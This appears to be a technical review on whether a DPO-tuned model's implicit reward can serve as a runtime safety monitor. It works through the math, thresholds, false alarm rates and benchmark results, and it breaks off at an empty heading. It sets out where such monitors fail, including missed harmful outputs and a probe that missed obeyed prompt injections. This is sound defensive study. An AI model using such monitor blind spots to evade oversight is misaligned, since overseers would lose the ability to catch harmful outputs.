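# Using a preference-tuned model's implicit reward as a runtime safety monitor

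## Preference tuning, implicit reward and runtime monitors

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) tunes a language model on human judgements about which of two answers is better. Comparing the tuned model with the model before tuning gives a score for any answer to any prompt, called the implicit reward. It is the logarithm of the ratio of the answer's probability under the tuned model to its probability under the original model, multiplied by a constant from training. The score is high for answers that tuning made more likely and low for answers it made less likely. If the people who labelled the data preferred harmless answers to harmful ones, a low score might be a sign of harm, and an operator could monitor the score while the model serves users and step in when it drops.

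Using the implicit reward as a monitor is attractive because it requires no further training. It is computed from the probabilities of two models that the developer already has, whereas a safety classifier needs its own training run on labelled examples of harm. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) includes code for the method, which computes the score in one line as a constant times the difference between two log-probabilities.

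Nobody appears to have published a test of a preference-tuned model's implicit reward as a runtime safety monitor, using a fixed threshold to catch harmful outputs. But researchers have used the implicit reward to judge answers, detect unusual text and find errors. How far those results apply to a runtime monitor depends on what the implicit reward measures and what properties a monitor's score must have.

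### From preference pairs to the DPO loss

A preference pair consists of one prompt, x, and two responses, one of which a labeller marked as better. One of the datasets that Rafailov and colleagues used, Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dialogues, holds 170,000 conversations that each end in such a pair. To get from choices to numbers, researchers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It supposes that every response y has a hidden reward r(x, y), and that the chance of a person preferring one response to another depends only on the gap between their rewards:

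P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) )

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). If the two rewards are equal, each response is preferred 50% of the time. The response with the higher reward is preferred 73% of the time if the gap is 1, and 95% of the time if the gap is 3. Adding the same number to both rewards doesn't change these probabilities.

Before DPO, developers used such pairs in two stages, under the name of reinforcement learning from human feedback. They first fitted a separate reward model to the pairs. They then tuned the language model by reinforcement learning to earn high reward without straying far from where it began. Write π for the policy (the model under tuning, seen as a probability distribution over responses) and π₀ for the reference model (the frozen starting point). The objective is to maximise

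average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The second term is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) over the policy's own responses. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities to responses and grows as their distributions diverge. The coefficient β sets how heavily this divergence is penalized. The penalty keeps the policy's responses close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

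This objective has an exact solution, and the route to it is short. Fix one prompt.

1. Both terms are averages over the policy's responses, so they fold into one: the average of r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ).
2. Dividing by −β turns the maximum into a minimum. The task is now to minimise the average of log π(y|x) − log( π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) ).
3. This would be a KL divergence if the second expression were a probability distribution, but its values do not sum to one. Dividing by their sum, Z(x) = Σ π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β), repairs that. Call the repaired distribution πᵣ. The quantity to minimise becomes KL(π ‖ πᵣ) − log Z(x).
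4. Z(x) does not depend on the policy, and a KL divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when its two distributions are identical. So the best policy is πᵣ itself:

πᵣ(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x)

In words, the best policy takes the reference model, multiplies the probability of each response by a factor that grows with its reward, and rescales. DPO depends on reading this equation backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

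r(x, y) = β log( πᵣ(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)

The first term is the implicit reward. The second is a prompt constant, which varies between prompts but is the same for every response to a given prompt. It cannot be computed in practice because Z(x) is a sum over every response the model could give.

DPO gets by without it. Under the Bradley-Terry model only the gap between two rewards matters, the two responses in a pair share a prompt, and so β log Z(x) cancels. What remains contains only the two models' probabilities. With y⁺ for the preferred response and y⁻ for the rejected one, the loss for a single pair is

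−log σ( β log( π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x) ) − β log( π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x) ) )

Each training step raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one. The more the implicit reward favors the rejected response, the larger the update. Training uses no separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

The loss depends only on the gap between the implicit rewards of the preferred and rejected responses, so training can lower it while making the preferred response less probable, as long as the rejected response's probability falls faster. Lambert points this out in *Lecture 6* of a course on post-training and illustrates it with a training run on a small open model, OLMo 1B. A good answer can therefore have a negative implicit reward, and zero is not a natural threshold between good and bad answers.

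### What the score leaves open

The implicit reward recovers the original reward up to a function of the prompt. Rafailov and colleagues call two reward functions equivalent if they differ only by such a function, and they prove that equivalent rewards predict the same human preferences and lead to the same optimal policy. They also prove that each class of equivalent rewards contains exactly one member of the form β log( π / π₀ ). If a class had two such members, one policy would equal the other times a factor that depends only on the prompt. Each policy's probabilities sum to one, so that factor must be one and the two members are the same. The implicit reward is therefore the member of the class for which Z(x) equals one on every prompt.

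Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, the reference model gives each a probability of one half, β is 1, and the true rewards are 0 and 1.1. The optimal policy then gives the answers probabilities of about 25% and 75%, and their implicit rewards are −0.69 and 0.41. The implicit rewards preserve the gap of 1.1 but not the absolute level, so true rewards of 10 and 11.1 would have produced the same policy and the same implicit rewards. Losing the level doesn't matter when comparing two answers to the same prompt, but it does matter for a runtime monitor, which has to compare answers to different prompts.

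The theorem requires that the reference model give every response some probability and that Z(x) be finite, as *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) states in an appendix. The same appendix cautions that a policy's implicit reward changes as the policy learns from comparisons, so the formula does not show that the policy is maximising a fixed reward that existed beforehand. The existence of an implicit reward also proves little. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025), a monograph on image-generating models, notes that one can define an implicit reward from any policy, provided that the reference could also have produced whatever the policy produces. Even a pair of badly trained models defines one, so experiments are needed to tell whether the reward tracks anything a person would care about.

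Such experiments naturally compare the implicit reward with an explicit reward model, which is a language model with an added output layer that turns its internal representation of a prompt and response into a single number. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, stress how similar the two kinds of reward model are. Both can be trained from the same language model, on the same preference pairs, with the same Bradley-Terry loss. They differ only in whether the reward is computed through the added layer or from the language model's probabilities, which makes comparisons between them unusually clean.

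An explicit reward model does not entirely avoid the prompt-constant problem either, because its loss also depends only on differences in reward between answers to the same prompt. The data therefore leave the overall reward level for each prompt undetermined. Rafailov and colleagues mention that earlier developers set this level by normalising their reward models so that the average reward was zero for every prompt.

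### What an alarm needs

A runtime monitor scores a deployed model's outputs and raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) studies nearly the simplest version. The monitor receives a safety signal at each step of a response or conversation and raises an alarm the first time the signal falls below a fixed number. The operator might then halt the response, run a stronger checker or ask a human to look.

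Runtime monitoring is harder than ranking two answers because the monitor sees only one output, with nothing to compare it to. It must apply the same threshold to a question about chemistry and a request for a poem. It also needs a low false positive rate, which is the share of harmless outputs it flags, because nearly everything it checks is harmless. A rate of 5% would mean 50,000 false alarms per million harmless exchanges. Working systems aim far lower. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's newer safeguard against dangerous weapons questions flagged 0.05% of production traffic. Its predecessor flagged 0.38%, which had limited how widely the company could deploy it.

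A monitor must also detect harm early, because one that waits for the complete response either delays every answer or lets users read the harmful ones before it withdraws them. Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Judgment to Interference*, trained a monitor to judge unfinished responses. It came close to the accuracy of full-response detectors after seeing, on average, the first 18% of the tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes). The implicit reward can at least be computed on an unfinished response, since the probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities and the score can be updated with each new token.

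Three measures recur in the evidence: pairwise accuracy, AUROC, and the detection rate at a stated false positive rate. Pairwise accuracy is the share of preference pairs in which a score ranks the better response higher; guessing gives 50%. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a detector scores a random harmful example as more suspicious than a random harmless one, with ties counting half; guessing gives 0.5. Pairwise accuracy compares responses to the same prompt, while AUROC usually compares responses across prompts. Only the detection rate describes how a monitor would perform in use, with a fixed threshold for raising an alarm.

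A monitor can have a high AUROC and still miss attacks at the threshold chosen for it. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, tested a monitor that used a software agent's internal activations to predict whether the agent would obey malicious instructions hidden in its data. The monitor's AUROC was 0.92, but at a threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed. Gao had set 40 such cases as the minimum for a firm conclusion, so this result is only a rough estimate. Related monitors with thresholds meant to allow 10% false alarms had false alarm rates of 19% to 20% on the test data.

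Two other calculations in Gao's paper apply to any monitor of this kind. The first shows how false alarms add up over repeated checks. If each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, ten independent checks of one harmless task will set off at least one alarm 40% of the time. The second gives the amount of data needed to set a threshold. Being 95% confident that a monitor's false positive rate is at most 5% takes at least 59 independent harmless cases, and by the same formula a limit of 0.1% takes about 3,000. An operator who wanted to rely on the implicit reward would therefore still have to collect labelled examples, even though the reward needs no further training.

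A fair comparison of two monitors holds the false positive rate equal. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) explain in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* that any monitor catches more harm if it flags more of everything.

### What the score costs to run

The policy's part of the implicit reward takes almost no extra computation, because the deployed policy already computes each token's probability as it generates text, and the operator only has to save the numbers. The rest requires an extra pass over the same prompt and response through the reference model, which is normally as large as the policy and must also be kept in memory. Scoring a finished text is faster than generating it, but a monitor that acts midway through a response needs the reference model to score tokens as fast as the policy generates them.

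*Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) uses log-ratios to grade steps of reasoning, and reports that serving both the scorer and its reference model takes twice the compute of serving an ordinary step-grading model. Its scorer is separate from the model that writes the answers. If the model writing the answers is also the scorer, its probabilities are already available from generation, and only the reference model needs an extra pass. The paper also reports that leaving out the reference loses little or no accuracy when the scorer starts from a strong model that has already had preference tuning. That test involved picking the best of several answers to one problem, so the result may not carry over to runtime monitoring.

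The policy's probabilities alone look much weaker as an alarm signal. Schirmer and colleagues used them to catch a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model's wrong solutions to mathematics problems. With a false alarm target of about 30%, the monitor caught around half of the wrong solutions, while a separately trained verifier caught more than 90%. The test covered mathematical errors rather than harmful text and involved no log-ratio, so it isn't direct evidence about the implicit reward, but it does make it unwise to assume that the reference pass is unnecessary. Trained classifiers also add computation, which Cunningham and colleagues put at 23% for Anthropic's earlier system. But a developer can choose a small classifier, whereas the size of the reference model is settled in advance.

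### Models tuned by reinforcement learning

Many current models get their final behaviour from reinforcement learning rather than DPO. A log-ratio can be computed for them too, as it can for any two models, but this leaves open whether it is a reward.

DPO fits the log-ratio directly to human labels, so the log-ratio can be read as a reward, at least on data like the training pairs. With reinforcement learning, that reading assumes that training reached or came near the optimum πᵣ of the objective above, and that the objective's penalty was anchored to the same reference model used in the ratio. Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026) make this assumption explicitly in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*. They took a 1.5-billion-parameter model from before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, and used the log-ratio between the two versions as a reward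 for training other models. One of these, Qwen3-1.7B, rose from 48.3% to 58.3% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition. This is good evidence that the log-ratio carries information about the reward, but weaker evidence that it would work as an alarm, because training averages over many noisy scores and an alarm acts on one.

Feng and colleagues also point out that we can't recover β or the scale of the original reward from the two models. The log-ratio is therefore in unknown units, and a threshold chosen for one pair of models can't be reused for another.

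The derivation above also assumes that a response is one uninterrupted piece of text, whereas agents use tools and receive replies from the outside world partway through. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (Oh, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that when those replies are unpredictable, the log-ratio no longer gives the reward. It instead gives the advantage, a reinforcement learning term for how much better an action is than the policy's average prospects from the same position. An agent that has got itself into a bad position can therefore score well for an action that is better than its average prospects from there.

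Oh and colleagues advise against using a reference model too far from the tuned model, because general differences in style obscure the signal. They also advise against one too close, because there is hardly any signal. Outsiders often have little choice, since most developers do not release the intermediate versions of their models. Even a well-chosen pair of models can only reflect what the training rewarded. If training rewarded correct answers to mathematics problems, the derivation gives no reason to expect a low score on a fluent and accurate recipe for poison.

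## Turning the score into an alarm, with worked numbers

The simplest alarm built on the implicit reward would compare every output's score with one fixed number and fire when the score falls below it. This has two problems, both of which simple arithmetic can show. First, the implicit reward leaves out the prompt constant, β log Z(x). Second, a model seldom writes text that tuning made much less probable.

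### One threshold, two prompts

This example assumes that β is 1 and that DPO has produced the exact optimal policy for the true rewards. The first prompt is a harmful request. The reference model complies with probability 0.9 and refuses with probability 0.1, and the true rewards are −1 for complying and +1 for refusing. The second prompt is a harmless question with a good answer and a mediocre one. The reference model gives each a probability of 0.5, and their true rewards are +2 and +0.5.

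The optimal policy multiplies each reference probability by e raised to the reward, then divides by the sum of these products, Z. For the harmful request the products are 0.331 and 0.272, so Z is 0.603 and log Z is −0.51. For the harmless question they are 3.695 and 0.824, so Z is 4.519 and log Z is 1.51. The implicit reward is the true reward minus log Z.

| Prompt and answer | Reference probability | Policy probability | True reward | Implicit reward |
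|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request, complies | 0.90 | 0.55 | −1 | −0.49 |
| Harmful request, refuses | 0.10 | 0.45 | +1 | 1.51 |
| Harmless question, good answer | 0.50 | 0.82 | +2 | 0.49 |
| Harmless question, mediocre answer | 0.50 | 0.18 | +0.5 | −1.01 |

Harmful compliance has the lowest true reward of the four answers, but the mediocre harmless answer has the lowest implicit reward. A threshold of −0.75 flags the mediocre answer and passes the harmful one. Any threshold high enough to flag the harmful answer also flags the mediocre one, which makes up 18% of the policy's answers to the harmless question.

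Training worked correctly here, but the score leaves out the prompt constant, which is a kind of average of the rewards that the reference model would earn on that prompt, weighted towards the high ones. Without the constant, the score compares each answer with what the reference model usually produces for the same prompt. Complying with a harmful request therefore scores closer to zero the more often the reference model complied. Harmful compliance would score −1.43 with a reference model that complied half the time. It scores −0.49 at 90%, and would score −0.06 at 99%. This makes the alarm weakest on the harmful requests that the reference model was most likely to fulfil.

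The constant can't be recovered from the two models. The natural way to estimate Z(x) is to average e^(r/β) over answers sampled from the reference model, but the two models supply only the implicit reward, whose Z(x) is 1 for every prompt. *Reward Auditor* (2025) drops Z(x) when it scores DPO models, but justifies this only for comparing responses to the same prompt.

### Why a model's own outputs rarely score low

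Now suppose the prompt constant were not a problem. The average log-ratio over the policy's own responses is the KL divergence of the policy from the reference model, which is never negative. In the example, it is 0.41 for the harmful request and 0.22 for the harmless question. The deployed model's outputs therefore score at or above zero on average, and a basic probability bound limits how often they can score far below zero.

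Take all the responses to a prompt whose log-ratio is −c or lower. The policy gives each of them at most e^(−c) times the probability that the reference model gives it. Add these up. The reference model's probabilities total at most 1, so the policy's total at most e^(−c):

share of the policy's own responses with log( π / π₀ ) ≤ −c is at most e^(−c)

With c = 5 the limit is 0.67%. If 10% of a model's outputs are harmful, then even an alarm that never fired on anything harmless would catch at most 6.7% of the harmful ones. (These are log-ratios. With β at 0.1, a common setting, a log-ratio of −5 is an implicit reward of −0.5.)

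Monitoring the response as it grows doesn't raise this limit. If the alarm fires the first time the log-ratio of the text so far falls to −c or below, no response passes through two of the partial responses at which it can first fire. The reference model's probabilities for all of these partial responses therefore total at most 1, and the policy's total at most e^(−c). This is a case of Ville's inequality, a 1939 result that limits the chance that a random quantity ever climbs past a given level, if the quantity is never negative and never expected to rise from one step to the next. Here the quantity is the reference model's probability for the text so far divided by the policy's.

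The limit loosens as harm gets rarer. If 1% of outputs are harmful, the same alarm could catch up to 67% of them, and below 0.67% the limit no longer restricts how much it could catch. A tighter limit uses the reference model's rate of harm. The share of the tuned model's outputs that are harmful and score −c or lower is at most e^(−c) times that rate. Suppose the reference model produces harm 10% of the time and tuning has cut this to 1%. The alarm at −5 catches no more than 6.7% of the remaining harm. It could catch half only if tuning had cut the rate at least 74-fold, so an alarm on low scores can work well only against behaviour that tuning has already almost eliminated.

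The limit helps the operator because it also caps false alarms. A threshold of −7.6 guarantees that the alarm fires on no more than about 0.05% of outputs, the rate at which Anthropic's newer safeguard flagged production traffic. The operator can set this threshold without labelled data, but the guarantee does not ensure that any of the flagged outputs are harmful.

No such limit applies to high log-ratios. A policy could always respond with a text that its reference model would produce once in a million attempts, and an alarm for unusually high scores would then fire every time. People searching for behaviour planted by fine-tuning look for high log-ratios.

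### When the limit lapses

The argument holds only if the text is sampled from exactly the distribution whose probabilities go into the ratio. This condition fails in four ways that are common enough to matter.

Low scores can be frequent when the text comes from another model. On the reference model's own text, for example, the average log-ratio is minus a KL divergence, as *From r to Q* (2024) points out. An operator could keep a DPO-tuned model and its reference as a separate monitor for a third model's outputs. This removes the limit on how often low scores can occur, but it also loses much of the compute savings, because both scoring models must be run in addition to the model that generates the text.

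Operators also change the sampling temperature. Lowering it makes likely tokens even more likely, and at zero the policy always gives its most probable answer. For the harmful request above, that answer is compliance, so every output scores −0.49, even though the limit for scores that low is 61% of outputs. The limit would hold again if the ratio used the temperature-adjusted probabilities.

A third departure is to score the response under a different prompt. If a jailbreak gets the policy to comply, the operator could remove the jailbreak and score the same response as an answer to the bare request. The score could be very low, because the policy might almost never give that answer to the bare request. This looks like the most useful of the four departures for safety, but the operator has to be able to find the bare request inside the attack.

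The last is to look at short windows of text. A response can gain 10 in its opening and lose 8 over the next twenty tokens without its total going negative, and an alarm on windows would detect that drop. The limit still holds for a window that starts at one fixed position. But a 300-token response has hundreds of possible starting positions, and adding up a chance of up to 0.67% for each gives a limit too high to be useful.

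### Long answers and outlier tokens

The log-ratio of a response is the sum of the log-ratios of its tokens, so its size depends on length. Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, measured the token values on a fixed set of responses, 58,655 tokens in all. For a Mistral-7B model tuned by DPO, the average was −0.30 per token. At that rate a 20-token answer totals about −6 and a 400-token answer about −118. A fixed threshold on the total would largely sort such text by length. (The average can be negative because the model did not write these responses, so the limit above doesn't apply.)

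A few tokens account for most of the fall in the score. In the Mistral model, the lowest 5% of tokens account for about two thirds of the total fall, and the lowest single token scored −22.6. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, most tokens scored between −2.5 and 2.5, but the lowest token in a response was typically near −10, enough to cancel much of what the other tokens contributed. The most frequent outliers in the Mistral model were full stops, line breaks, "the" and commas, rather than objectionable words.

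The usual remedy is to divide by the number of tokens. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser, 2026) builds this division into training, along with margins that reflect how strongly labellers preferred one response. It also learns a scale for each prompt, between ½ and 2, and divides the gap between the two responses' rewards by that scale. The tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct won 21.62% of comparisons with GPT-4-Turbo's answers on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following that corrects for length, while ordinary DPO won 16.39%. These results are evidence about the model's answers, but provide little evidence about how well its score would work as an alarm. The prompt scale doesn't supply the missing constant, because it stretches or shrinks the gap between two rewards, and the constant still cancels out of that gap.

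Khorasani and colleagues also show why one can't fit such quantities separately for each prompt. Most prompts in their data come with only one pair of responses, and one comparison cannot separate the scale from the reward gap. They therefore fit one network across all prompts. To keep training data from biasing the fit, they train five auxiliary policies, each on four fifths of the prompts, and score each pair with the policy that had not seen its prompt.

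Averaging the score per token has two drawbacks for a runtime monitor. First, it dilutes the effect of a few very low scores. Ten tokens at −3 each in an otherwise neutral answer of 500 tokens lower the average by only 0.06. Second, the limit on low scores still applies when the policy scores its own text. An average of −0.1 over 200 tokens is a total of −20, and at most about two in a billion of the policy's own responses can have a total that low. A per-token threshold that looks easy to cross will therefore almost never trigger the alarm on the policy's own long answers.

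### Likelihood displacement

So far we have assumed an ideal policy. In real DPO training, preferred responses can lose probability even as the loss falls. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this effect likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. The lost probability moves to other responses, and the DPO loss doesn't control which ones.

Their simplest experiments use one prompt and one-token answers. The prompt presents a statement and asks whether the model would say it. After ordinary fine-tuning, they ran DPO on that prompt for 100 steps. When they trained the small model OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" dropped from 0.85 to 0.01 on average. A drop that size lowers the log-ratio of the preferred answer by about 4.4. After five steps, "Yes" had gained the most probability, rising by 0.40. By step 25, most of the probability had shifted to other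 spellings of "no", so the reversal of meaning was temporary in this case. The preferred token's probability fell by at least 0.21 in every configuration of these experiments.

Their second experiment, on safety, used two models that already refused most unsafe requests. They sampled two responses to each of several hundred such requests and marked refusals as better than compliance. For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals, so the training mostly taught the models to prefer one refusal to another. After DPO, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. Rates on held-out prompts fell similarly.

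This would reverse the alarm, so that low scores would tend to flag refusals. In the Llama model, non-refusals rose from 25.6% to 66.6% of responses. As a group, they became 2.6 times as probable as under the reference model, a log-ratio of about +0.96. The log-ratio for refusals as a group was about −0.80. Razin and colleagues did not score individual responses this way, and single responses will differ from the group figures.

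Displacement has several compatible explanations. Razin and colleagues trace it to pairs whose two responses have similar internal representations in the model, so pushing one down drags the other with it. They measured this similarity, trained models on subsets of 512 pairs, and found that models trained on subsets with higher similarity lost more probability on the preferred responses. Edit distance, the number of changes that turn one text into the other, did not predict the loss. *DPO-Shift* (2025) also attributes displacement to similar pairs, and multiplies the rejected response's reward by a factor between 0 and 1 so that the loss pushes it down less hard. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) attributes it to the logarithm being steeper at low values. Once the rejected response has become improbable, each further small cut in its probability lowers the loss a great deal, so the rejected term can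 come to dominate training.

*From r to Q* argues that some decline in implicit reward is to be expected. The average log-ratio on the reference model's own text starts at zero and must become negative as the policy moves away from the reference. Developers often make the reference model by fine-tuning on the preferred responses, so those responses resemble its own text and their log-ratios should fall too. In a test with Pythia 2.8B on summaries of Reddit posts, the implicit rewards of preferred and rejected summaries both fell when training began with this fine-tuning. Without it, the rewards of preferred summaries stayed above zero. On this account, a negative score on a good answer is no sign of a fault, but that doesn't help someone choose a threshold.

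### Repairs made during training

DPO ignores the level of the score, so the obvious repair is to train the level too. *Cal-DPO* (Xiao, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt. It calls an implicit reward calibrated if the log-ratio equals r/β for every response in the data, and it adds a squared penalty for deviations. On UltraFeedback, a large set of preference pairs, the rewards of preferred responses fell below zero under DPO but rose and stayed positive under Cal-DPO.

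That definition omits Z(x), which causes a problem in the two-prompt example. For the harmful request, calibration requires log-ratios of −1 and +1, which correspond to probabilities of 0.33 and 0.27, totaling 0.60. For the harmless question, the probabilities would total 4.52. No model can meet either requirement, because probabilities must sum to one. In practice, a preference pair covers only two of countless possible responses, so a model may be able to meet the targets for that pair by adjusting the probabilities of other responses.

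True rewards are rarely available, so Xiao and colleagues substitute +½ for every preferred response and −½ for every rejected one. With β at 0.1, the target log-ratios are +5 and −5. This puts all prompts on one scale, but the scale reflects only whether a response won or lost within its pair, not how harmful it is. A slightly dull answer that lost to a better one gets the same target as dangerous instructions that lost to a refusal, and the less harmful of two harmful answers gets +5.

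Im and colleagues take a different approach. They blame displacement on the neglect of Z(x), and illustrate it with three responses, A, B and C, to which the reference model gives probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The only training pair prefers B to A. DPO may push both of them down, and C gains although no labeller ever saw it. Suppose, to put numbers on it, that the policy ends at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7. Then C has a log-ratio of 0.85 and the preferred B has −0.41, so if C is harmful, the alarm sees it as the best of the three. Their remedy is a penalty on any change in the pair's combined probability:

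λ · [ log( (π(y⁺|x) + π(y⁻|x)) / (π₀(y⁺|x) + π₀(y⁻|x)) ) ]²

Here λ sets the strength of the penalty. The version they use first adjusts each probability for length by taking its n-th root, where n is the number of tokens. With the total for A and B held at 0.7, training might end with A, B and C at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. C then scores zero, which is reasonable for a response the data don't cover.

They call the resulting method N-DPO, and its effect on the score is mixed. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, pairwise accuracy rose from 74.7% to 77.2% on UltraFeedback, the source of the training data, and from 68.2% to 75.0% on HelpSteer2, which was not used for training. It fell from 59.6% to 58.7% on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dialogues, the dataset closest to safety. N-DPO's scores are also not centred on zero, despite the "normalized" in its name. On the fixed set of responses, the average score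 per token went from −0.30 under DPO to −0.48 under N-DPO for Mistral, and from −0.16 to −0.38 for a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model. The lowest token score rose from −57 to −28 for OLMo but fell from −23 to −40 for Mistral. Some of these differences may come from the training settings, which Im and colleagues chose separately for each method based on the quality of the answers.

The penalty also doesn't change the two-prompt example. Each prompt has only two possible answers, so their combined probability is 1 under both models and the penalty is zero. Harmful compliance still scores −0.49 and the mediocre answer −1.01. Conserving a pair's probability guards against displacement, a fault in training, but the prompt constant would be missing even if training were flawless.

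Preventing the fall in refusals can make the score less accurate. Razin and colleagues could prevent the fall by adding a fine-tuning term that rewards the model for making preferred responses more probable. But when Im and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with such a term, its pairwise accuracy fell to 37.7% on UltraFeedback and 32.0% on HelpSteer2, well below chance. Choosing better data looks safer. Razin and colleagues got higher refusal rates by keeping only the 5% of pairs with the least similar responses, and they saw no displacement when every pair contained a refusal and a compliant answer. Those are also the pairs whose labels carry information about harm.

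*Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics* (2026) uses "reward calibration" in a different sense, to mean rescaling how strongly each response affects the training update. Its code leaves the value of each reward unchanged, so it doesn't give a monitor a new scale. The limit on low scores still applies whatever the training method, because the proof of that limit requires only that the policy and the reference model are probability distributions.

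### Comparing with other answers to the same prompt

An operator can leave the score unrepaired and compare only answers to the same prompt. The monitor generates alternative answers, scores them along with the actual output, and raises an alarm if the actual output scores far below the alternatives. The prompt constant cancels in this comparison, as it does in the DPO loss.

In the example, harmful compliance scores 2.0 below the refusal, and the mediocre harmless answer scores 1.5 below the good one. A threshold of −1.75 on the gap now separates them correctly. Using the gap also avoids the limit on low scores. Compliance has a gap of −2.0 and makes up 55% of the policy's responses to the harmful request, while at most 13.5% of those responses could have a log-ratio of −2 or lower. This is possible because the refusal's score is high, and no such limit applies to high scores.

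The success is partly luck, because a gap measures how much worse an answer is than the best alternative, not how harmful it is. If the good harmless answer had been worth 3 instead of 2, the mediocre one would have trailed it by 2.5 and set off the alarm first. Subtracting the policy's average score for the prompt, instead of the best alternative's score, also gives the wrong order, with −0.90 for harmful compliance and −1.23 for the mediocre answer.

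The alternatives must also include a better response, in this case a refusal. If the operator draws one more response from the policy, there is a 55% chance that it also complies, which leaves a gap of zero. With four draws, the chance that none is a refusal falls to 9%. The reference model refuses only one time in ten, so drawing from it would take 23 draws to do as well. Each draw is a full answer, which adds compute and delay to every request. Rafailov and colleagues mention that developers of earlier reward models used a human-written answer as the baseline for each prompt, in effect a one-sample estimate of the normalising term, but a live system has no human-written answer for a new question.

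Using a stock refusal as the baseline would take less compute. Both models can score the same short sentence after any prompt without generating anything, and the operator could raise an alarm when the refusal outscores the answer. The refusal and the answer would differ greatly in length, so the comparison would need one of the length corrections above, with its drawbacks. It would also work only if tuning had made refusals more likely relative to compliance on harmful requests. Tuning did the opposite in the Llama model that Razin and colleagues trained on pairs of refusals.

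## DPO models as judges on reward-model benchmarks

Researchers have often compared an answer with a refusal to the same prompt, but to grade reward models rather than to raise alarms. They use benchmarks, which are collections of preference pairs whose better response is already known. The evaluator scores each response separately and reports pairwise accuracy.

A DPO model can be tested on a reward-model benchmark without adaptation. The evaluator computes the log-ratio of each response, and the DPO model gets the pair right if the better response has the higher log-ratio. The evaluator ignores the coefficient β and the prompt constant because they don't affect which log-ratio is higher. The DPO model scores text that people or other models wrote, so the limit on how often a model's own outputs can score low doesn't apply.

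### RewardBench and its safety prompts

Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues presented RewardBench, the first benchmark built for reward models, in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (2024). Its main part has 2,985 pairs of responses on chat, reasoning and safety. In 490 of the 740 safety pairs, the prompt is a request that a model should refuse, and the better response refuses it. In the other 250, the prompt is a harmless question that contains alarming words, and the better response answers it. These 250 come from XSTest, a test set for exaggerated caution, which also supplies 154 of the requests to refuse. A judge that always preferred refusals would get 66% of the safety pairs right, so a judge can get a middling safety score while ignoring the prompt.

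The rankings are now mainly of historical interest because the models date from 2023 and 2024. Among open models, those trained specifically to judge took the first seven places. The best DPO model, StableLM 2 12B, came eighth with an overall score of 77.4, against 89.0 for the leader. On safety, the leader scored 92.2%, and the best DPO model in the top twenty scored 85.5%.

The gap was much wider on a fifth category, which consisted of test sets from older preference datasets. The explicit reward models in the top twenty scored between 71% and 75% on it, while the DPO models scored between 48% and 56%, close to chance. Some explicit reward models had trained on other parts of the same datasets, which would raise their scores. But Lambert and colleagues note that the Starling reward models had not, and the larger of these still scored 71.4%. The weak DPO results suggest that the implicit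 reward may be unreliable on text unlike its training pairs.

A model's overall safety score also doesn't show which kind of mistake it makes. On the XSTest prompts, Tulu 2 70B, a DPO model from the Allen Institute for AI, chose correctly for 85.7% of the requests that should be refused and 90.4% of the questions that should be answered. Qwen1.5-14B-Chat got 80.5% and 41.6%, so it usually rated a refusal above a helpful answer to a harmless question. A Zephyr model built on Google's Gemma got 51.3% and 92.4%.

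### Leaving out the reference model

An operator could run one model instead of two by dropping the reference model and using the tuned model's probabilities alone. Lambert and colleagues tried this with fourteen DPO models. Safety accuracy fell for every model, by 28 points on average and by almost 49 in the worst case, while reasoning accuracy rose by about 3 points on average. The reasoning result fits the finding in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* that dropping the reference does little harm when choosing between solutions to a mathematics problem, but the fall in safety accuracy suggests that this finding doesn't carry over to safety.

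Response length is one likely source of error. Every token's log-probability is zero or negative, so an extra token can never raise the total, and the raw score favours short responses. Subtracting the reference model's total removes much of this effect, because the reference model also gives long responses low totals.

When Lambert and colleagues replaced the correct reference model with a similar model that had a different base, accuracy fell to about the level of guessing. This is a practical problem for anyone monitoring a model that another company built. The developers of Mixtral and of the Qwen chat models, for example, said they had used DPO but did not document which reference model they had used.

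### A comparison with matched training data

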